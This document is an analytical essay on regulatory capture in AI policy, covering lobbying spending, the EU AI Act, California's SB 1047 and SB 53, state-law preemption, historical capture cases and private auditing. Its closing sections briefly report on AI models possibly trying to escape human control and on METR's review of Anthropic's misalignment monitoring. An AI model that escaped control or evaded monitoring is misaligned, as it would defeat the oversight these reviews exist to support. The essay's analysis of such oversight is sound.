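| European Union | AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces for general-purpose models | Requires risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover since August 2026 |
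| Britain | AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement, with no power to block a release |

The newest American arrangement is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

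Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI developers, though its members have proposed many AI bills. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) cites a count of at least 99 introduced in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

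Even the binding rules leave details open to dispute. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". Few voters will follow a dispute over that definition, and Culpepper found that business does best on issues that few voters follow.

### What did the experts see in 2024?

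In January and February 2024, before any of these rules applied, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers about which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
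| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about how a company trained a model |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage of AI |

Interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that in early 2024, companies mainly tried to influence what officials believed. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents. Donations came up in only four interviews, and only one expert mentioned overwhelming officials with documents, the danger Wendy Wagner described.

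Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. There was little policy to capture at the time. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any decision.

### Why 249 instances of capture don't measure capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, retaliation and "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

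The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a set of 100 they had collected because the articles concerned AI regulation and seemed credible. The other 75 were Reuters reports. The researchers searched Google News for three periods around international AI summits, which gave 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, filtered the headlines by keyword, picked 181 relevant articles by hand and sampled 75 of them.

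The results depended heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection and 3 percent of the Reuters sample, so the choice of source changed the measured rate about thirteenfold. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

The articles were also hard to classify. Two people read each one separately. Their choices of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles and had no overlap for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

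The larger problem is that most of the mechanisms don't meet the two-part test for capture. Many of the instances involve companies breaking or stretching copyright, privacy or competition laws. That may be wrong, but a company that ignores a law has not necessarily influenced the people who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, although they also call it an emergency. Their list is a useful guide to what to look for, but the total mostly reflects which articles they read and how many kinds of things they counted.

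### Do companies swamp regulators with evidence?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for Wagner's information capture in 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments from ten agencies, removed short comments, duplicates and unusable attachments, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

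Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

This is limited evidence against the theory. Wagner was worried about volume, which the study excludes by comparing comments of equal length. The study also measures what people sent to agencies, but doesn't test whether the agencies changed anything in response. It can't measure private meetings, which the experts in 2024 thought were far more important.

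### When safety research becomes an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI safety techniques can change future law, as lobbying does. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a firm avoid existing law and lobbying that changes future law. If companies run the tests that determine whether a model is dangerous, officials come to depend on the companies' expertise, and voluntary commitments start to look like a substitute for law.

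These examples come from the companies' submissions. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of AI testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to focus on developing such tests. Google told the EU that techniques for protecting privacy would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets.

The weakest point in Yew and Judge's case for capture is that they don't claim the techniques fail. AI testing was immature in 2024, and an official who delayed a rule after hearing so from Anthropic may have been influenced by a true statement. The claim that testing is immature becomes suspicious if a company keeps making it however much the science improves. Comparing what each company said about testing in 2024 with what it says now would help show whether this has happened.

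### How much do AI companies spend on lobbying?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their lobbying spending fastest, but older technology companies still spend more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months and that Meta spent $5.9 million in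 the third quarter alone. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) uses a wider count and reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter. These figures exclude election spending. AI companies and their backers have given more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

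European figures cover the whole digital industry. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, estimated in October 2025 that the industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. An expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with the industry.

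These totals are a poor guide to results, because money rarely decided the lobbying contests that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. A total also doesn't show what a company wanted, and some AI companies favour more oversight, as the Project On Government Oversight notes. To find out what a company wanted, we have to compare the texts.

### Europe's AI Act and code of practice

OpenAI told the European Commission in 2022 that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" systems, the most heavily regulated category in the EU's AI Act, according to a 2023 Time report. The final Act did not put them in that category. It instead placed separate duties on their developers, which are heaviest for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

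Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that Cédric O, a former French minister who had become a co-founder and adviser at the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The proposal failed, but Mistral got a partial exemption for open-source models, which doesn't apply to the most capable ones.

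The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 after hearing from companies, researchers and campaigners. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Birhane and colleagues say that the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Large-scale discrimination was on the first draft's list but not the final one, although signatories must still consider whether a model poses other serious risks, including to fundamental rights.

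Removing discrimination from the list suited the companies, but some safety researchers had also argued for concentrating on catastrophes, and the EU already has laws against discrimination. The companies got less of what they wanted on outside testing. The code kept this requirement, which Google had criticised in early 2025, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified tester. Google signed the code anyway, but Meta refused. Meta would probably have signed a code written to please the industry.

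Companies have had more success with the timetable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. The proposal left the main duties on frontier models in place, so banks and hospitals that use AI stood to gain more time than frontier developers.

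### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic had asked for changes in July, including removing a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes this opposition as a fight by much of the industry against even a narrow requirement for documentation and review.

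Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
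| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation | $1 million |

For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The companies didn't get everything they asked for. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had joined the EU's code or a similar federal arrangement. SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reporting, and only through federal rules.

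California comes closer to the standard of proof than Europe does, because the companies acted deliberately and the law moved a long way in their direction. But Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them. Several members of Congress and some prominent academics had also opposed the bill. Newsom then asked a panel of experts for advice, and their report recommended much of the approach that SB 53 took. Nobody knows whether he would have signed SB 1047 if the companies had stayed silent.

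It is also unclear whether the public lost, because California never ran the annual audits, which might have caught dangers that published plans miss. If the audits would have been worth their cost, this is a case of weak capture, since Californians are still better protected than they were with no law.

### The fight over state laws

Many AI companies say they prefer one national law to fifty state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years without creating national safety rules to replace state ones. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive opposed it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025).

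President Trump then tried another approach, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order didn't ban state regulation, although Birhane and colleagues describe it that way.

The next attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Leading House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of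 state laws* (2026). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI.

Companies that wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws have so far lost. The proposed ban on state laws has shrunk from ten years to three, and Congress now discusses it together with federal audits. A good national law could protect people better than a patchwork of state laws, so preemption isn't necessarily capture. It would look more like capture if the national law were weak or nobody enforced it. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal banking regulators who blocked state mortgage laws before the 2008 crisis, which is a reason to look closely at what replaces the state rules.

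### Anthropic's draft bill

Wei and colleagues heard that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Private drafts are therefore better evidence of companies' positions than press releases. In October 2026, Politico published one such draft, a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Safety advocates said Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would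 rewrite it.

The criticisms of the first two provisions are strong. If anyone can be an evaluator, a developer can look for a lenient one, much as the lender Countrywide changed its regulator in 2007. And to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent, the government would need evidence held mostly by the company, which is the same problem Laffont and Tirole described.

Anthropic's draft is weaker than the rival bill but goes further than current federal law, which gives the government no power designed to block a dangerous model. Anthropic could fairly say that it was proposing a new restriction on itself. But it's also fair for critics to answer that Congress was already considering a tougher one, and that a company's draft can become the starting point for negotiations.

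The draft shows that Anthropic tried to write its own rules. But it has produced no law, so it can't yet be a case of capture.

### OpenAI's yardstick

A company can also influence a rule by choosing what the rule measures. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026).

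Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on up to N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 0.2, the perplexity falls to 5. Because better models score lower, a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a developer would need to prove its safeguards before training a model that scored below it.

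Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at, say, writing software without making it better at predicting text, so the model could become more dangerous without reaching the limit.

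Officials could not easily have produced that criticism themselves, because it relies on knowledge that few people outside these companies have. Rival developers can therefore do part of a regulator's work by criticizing each other. But neither company is neutral, because both would be subject to whichever measure is adopted. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study already worried in 2024 that companies would choose the tests by which others judge them. To use this debate, a government needs staff who can check the numbers.

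### Do developers want weak rules or strict ones?

Critics disagree about whether AI companies want strict regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks companies welcome regulation in general but fight specific bills. Conservative and free-market writers think the largest developers want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the second case with a theory called "Bootleggers and Baptists". When American towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds and bootleggers supported it because they sold more when the shops were shut. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about safety, and the bootleggers are established developers facing fierce competition. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) similarly expects laws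 written for a particular technology to entrench the biggest firms. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) goes further and argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulations because they originated with it.

The charge that frontier developers have used regulation to shut out smaller competitors fails the first part of the two-part test, because that harm hasn't happened so far. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models, but Congress has not created such a license. The laws that exist mostly spare small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations used in training. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that rules could add little to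 the existing barriers to entry, since training a leading model may cost a billion dollars.

The R Street Institute also shows only that seeking strict rules might be rational for a large developer, not that any developer has done so. It would prefer that private standard-setters and insurers govern AI instead, which is close to the voluntary system that Yew and Judge think the industry has been steering governments towards.

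The evidence on the second part of the test is much better for the charge that developers want weak rules. It is on record that companies opposed SB 1047 and won, lobbied for the ten-year ban and lost, and asked Europe for a delay and got part of what they wanted. The first part of the test remains in dispute, because people disagree about how much a strict AI law would protect them and how much useful technology it would delay. Most people who think that catastrophic risks are serious will see the loss of California's audits as a harm to the public, while someone who shares Dickinson's view will think the public is better off without them.

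A third possibility, which a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, is that a large company may want the law to require whatever it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 is close to this for Anthropic, which had published a safety plan two years before the law required one. Such a law would inconvenience a few other companies without changing how the leading ones behave. It would also be hard to recognise as capture, because the companies and some of the people who worry about them would both be asking for it.

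## Can capture be expected to spread across a whole industry?

A rule that favours one company usually favours its competitors too, so capture can benefit a whole industry even if only a few firms worked for it. Capture spreads less easily to other agencies, countries or industries. American railroads, for example, helped bring trucks under the railroads' own regulator, which then spent decades protecting truckers from railroads. Frontier AI developers mostly want one national law instead of many state laws, but in 2026 two camps of AI companies and investors spent more than $20 million on opposite sides of one primary election.

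### Four kinds of spread

People who warn that capture will spread may mean any of four things:

- **From one firm to its rivals.** One company obtains a favourable rule, and its competitors benefit from it or learn to obtain their own.
- **From one agency to others.** An industry that has won over one regulator uses it to weaken a second, or the second copies the first's decisions.
- **From one country to others.** A government loosens its rules, and others follow because they fear losing investment.
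- **From one industry to the next.** An agency takes charge of a new industry, which then captures it, or a new industry copies an older one's methods.

Several regulators can be lenient at the same time without having influenced one another. Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, so a national recession could make many of them more lenient in the same year. Evidence of spread has to show that one case helped cause another.

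### Why capture spreads, and why it stops

If Congress drops a requirement to test AI models, every developer saves the cost of the tests, including those that never lobbied. Firms in one industry also tend to share a regulator, a trade association, and a pool of staff who move between employers. The patent examiners whom Tabakovic and Wollmann studied were generous to their future employers and to other firms in the same postal district, so hoping for a job at one company can bias an examiner's decisions about several.

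Competition for investment can spread weak rules across borders. In January 2007 a report commissioned by Senator Charles Schumer and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, warned that New York was losing financial business to London, and it recommended lighter regulation, partly on the British model. Officials in each city feared losing jobs to the other, so this argument could work without banks capturing regulators in both. It looked much weaker after the 2008 crash. Strict rules can also spread, since a company that sells one product worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the rules of the strictest large market than to make several versions.

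Free riding limits how hard an industry lobbies, because each firm would rather leave the work to others. By Olson's logic, though, this is weak protection against capture when an industry has a few very large firms.

Conflict between firms is a stronger limit. A rule that raises costs for everyone may help the firm that can best afford them, which gives its rivals a reason to oppose it. Other industries may also object, especially if they are customers. Capture should therefore spread most easily among competitors when it lowers costs for all of them. Carpenter and Moss use the same reasoning to explain why weakened rules now seem more common than barriers to entry.

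### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can also gain wide support because different groups want it for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle argued that lasting regulations often have both "Baptists", who support them on moral grounds and give politicians a respectable reason to act, and "bootleggers", who profit from them. The two groups can support the same law without being in contact. The R Street Institute has applied this theory to AI.

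American rules on coal smoke are an example. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions alone would have let each power station choose the cheaper method, but the eastern producers would have lost customers.

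An alliance of this kind can help a rule spread from place to place, because the moral argument works wherever there are sincere campaigners. But it rarely unites an industry. The scrubber rule, for example, helped eastern coal producers and hurt western ones.

Some companies will profit from almost any good rule, so the presence of a bootlegger doesn't show that a rule is bad. The rule's details are better evidence. The scrubber rule is suspicious because it required an expensive method when a cheaper one could have served the same purpose. An AI safety law would be suspicious too if, for instance, it accepted only a test that one developer had designed and could run more cheaply than its rivals.

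### From railroads to trucks

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants had complained for years about railroad rates. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads themselves were the most important supporters of federal regulation. They had tried to fix rates through private agreements called pools, but members kept cheating. Kolko thought they wanted Washington to impose the stability they couldn't achieve on their own, and that they preferred one federal regulator to many hostile states.

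Some of the record does not fit Kolko's account well. The 1887 law banned pools, which many railroads wanted Congress to legalise. The historian Edward Purcell replied in 1967 that businessmen of many kinds, including merchants who shipped goods by rail, had pushed for regulation to protect themselves. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission deprived railroads of investment before the First World War by refusing to let them raise their rates.

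Kolko is more convincing about particular laws. For example, the railroads supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which banned the secret discounts that their biggest customers had been demanding. The railroads seem to have won some fights over regulation and lost others, so the early commission is a doubtful case of capture.

The commission became more protective after 1920, when Congress told it to let railroads earn a fair return. By then trucks were beginning to take the railroads' freight. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the commission too, with support from the railroads and many established truckers. Farm groups objected and won an exemption for unprocessed crops. Truckers already in business could keep their routes, but newcomers had to show that the public needed their service.

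The railroads had wanted protection from trucks, but truckers gained more from the arrangement. The commission often stopped railroads from cutting prices to win back freight. When the Southern Railway proposed in 1961 to cut its grain rates by about 60 percent, using new, larger cars, competitors objected, and the commission and the courts took about four years to settle the dispute. Peltzman found that, by 1970, truckers and their unionised workers benefited most from the commission's rules.

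This is the clearest case of capture moving from one industry to another through the same agency. But the railroads lost much of what the truckers gained, so it would be misleading to say the two industries captured the commission together.

### How airlines lost their protector

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes between states but had no authority over flights within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only inside California, charged about half what airlines under the board's control charged for similar distances. Because the board's power had not spread to flights within a state, critics could show what its rules cost passengers on interstate flights.

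Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the comparison in hearings in 1975. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board, and Kahn began to loosen its rules. Most major airlines opposed a change in the law, but United, the largest, supported one because it thought it would do better choosing its own routes. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

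Reform then spread to trucks and railroads. Congress loosened its controls on both in 1980, partly because airline fares had made the case for competition easier to explain. Reform took less than two years to spread from airlines to trucks, whereas capture had taken decades to spread from railroads to trucks.

### Why truckers kept their grip on the states

The 1978 airline law barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. The 1980 trucking law contained no such ban, and most states continued to control trips within their borders. Truckers appear to have kept their hold on most state regulators for at least another decade, and to have earned monopoly profits on those trips. Florida was an exception, having ended its controls in 1980.

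In 1994, 41 jurisdictions still regulated trucking within their borders to some degree. Congress ended this by extending the airline law's ban on state regulation to trucks. Rivalry between two delivery companies helped. Federal Express had persuaded a federal appeals court in 1991 that California couldn't regulate its trucks, because the company was legally an airline. United Parcel Service, legally a trucking company, then wanted the same freedom.

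State trucking rules are evidence against the idea that reform in one place will automatically reach others. They also complicate the argument over preemption in AI, because a national law ended capture in 1994 by overriding state laws. But that law removed rules that had protected an industry from competition, while a national AI law that overrode state safety rules without replacing them would remove rules that protect the public from an industry.

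American states also vary in how exposed they are to capture. McCann, Spencer and Wood compiled 58 indicators of capture risk for the states in *Measuring State Capture* (2021). These indicators record conditions that make capture easier, so a high score doesn't show that anyone has captured a state. High scores in two neighbouring states also don't show on their own that capture has spread between them, since both states could have the same weaknesses.

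### Two AI networks in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their backers were split into two opposing sides in the 2026 elections, and each side had one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats. The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*; and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

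| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
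| Other bets | $509,000 in a primary for Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, who lost in November | $600,000 against Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost; $960,000 in a primary for Rhett Marques of Alabama, who lost in November |

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a gift can still support election work indirectly, because covering a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning.

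By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Stan's figures for that race total about $23 million. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, so Leading the Future was trying to punish a legislator for regulating AI. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks were more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. AI groups' largest spending in a competitive race was between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, in support of Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

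The results are hard to read as a verdict on AI policy because Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans supported by either network lost (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day, or 87 percent, had records that it rated as favourable to AI. The article doesn't give the share of all House Republicans with that rating, so the figure doesn't show whether they were more likely to lose than other Republicans.

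AI money may even have become a liability. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements attacked or promised to restrain technology companies. One of these advertisements criticised Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight is a campaign group that wants Democrats to keep using this message. It published its count before election day, so the count shows only what campaigns expected to win votes. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

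### Copying the crypto industry

Political methods spread from one industry to another. Leading the Future followed the method that the crypto super PAC Fairshake used in 2024, which was to raise a huge fund, attack a few opponents and spend smaller sums on likely winners in both parties. Campaign Legal Center traces this approach back to oil and drug companies.

It is less clear that the methods work. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake's claim that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. A new industry that looked only at the overall win rate would copy a strategy that had mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway.

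Those small gifts may still influence votes. A senator in a safe seat doesn't need the money to win, but may remember who gave it when a bill comes up, and a win rate doesn't measure that. A better measure would compare how legislators voted on AI before and after they received support, but the new Congress has not yet had time to vote.

### Where do AI developers agree?

Most of the large American developers want a national framework that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the industry's consistent demand and says companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow them down and help China. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, included some preemption in its draft bill. The companies disagree about what should replace the state laws, so their money went to both sides of the New York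 primary.

Preemption would change the risk of capture even if it didn't change the industry's strength. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has a one in ten chance of capturing any legislature that writes AI rules. With 50 state laws, it should expect to capture about five legislatures and is almost certain (99.5 percent) to capture at least one. With a single national law, it has a one in ten chance of capturing the rules for the whole country, and otherwise captures nothing. In both cases, an average of 10 percent of states would be under captured rules.

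But if the national law fails, it fails everywhere at once, and no state is left to show what a better rule would have achieved, as California did for airlines with its cheap flights. The chance of capture probably also differs between Congress and the states. Congress attracts more attention than a state legislature, which should make it harder to capture quietly, but the industry would then also concentrate its money there.

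Developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have different interests from those that keep their models private. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model often can't monitor how people use it, and can't stop someone from removing its safeguards. A law that made developers watch for dangerous requests would therefore cost OpenAI or Anthropic some money but might make open release impossible. This helps explain why the French developer Mistral fought for an open-source exemption in Europe.

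Chinese developers are outside the American coalition, since US law bars foreign companies from spending on elections. Some of them release open-weight models, so strict American rules on open release would hurt them if the rules covered imported models, but help them if the rules applied only to American firms. American developers can argue against almost any domestic rule on the grounds that it would help Chinese competitors it doesn't cover. This argument is strongest against rules that would slow a company down a great deal, and weak against rules that are easy to follow, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan.

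So developers have a common interest in national rules that are cheap for everyone, and divided interests over licensing, liability and open models.

### Should developers choose their own inspectors?

Governments could let private bodies do some of the regulating. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The organisations would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

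The main arguments for this are speed and expertise. Developers change their models almost weekly, and Ball doubts that a central government agency could keep up. He would also certify whole companies, because a rule about models of a certain size soon covers outdated technology and the smaller firms that use it. With several certifiers, a government could compare methods before anyone knows which is best. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight.

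Developers may pick the most lenient certifier. Suppose an unsafe company has a one in ten chance of passing any given inspection, and five certifiers judge it independently. If it can apply to each in turn until one approves, its chance of passing rises to 41 percent. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and two obvious ones would be to publish every refusal and to withdraw a lax certifier's authority. But the legal protection also gives developers more to gain from certification, and in Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm will pay more for a favourable report when it has more to gain from one.

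An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. For this group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

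However, judging whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to verify. A second measurement can expose a dishonest pollution auditor, but a lenient AI evaluator can claim to have weighed the same uncertain evidence differently. This is why Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public.

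### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests models and reviews developers' claims about risk, is the nearest thing to a private inspector for frontier AI. It has no legal power to stop a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR publishes criticism of the companies it works with. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion (METR, 2026).

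METR's later reviews show how much outside review depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

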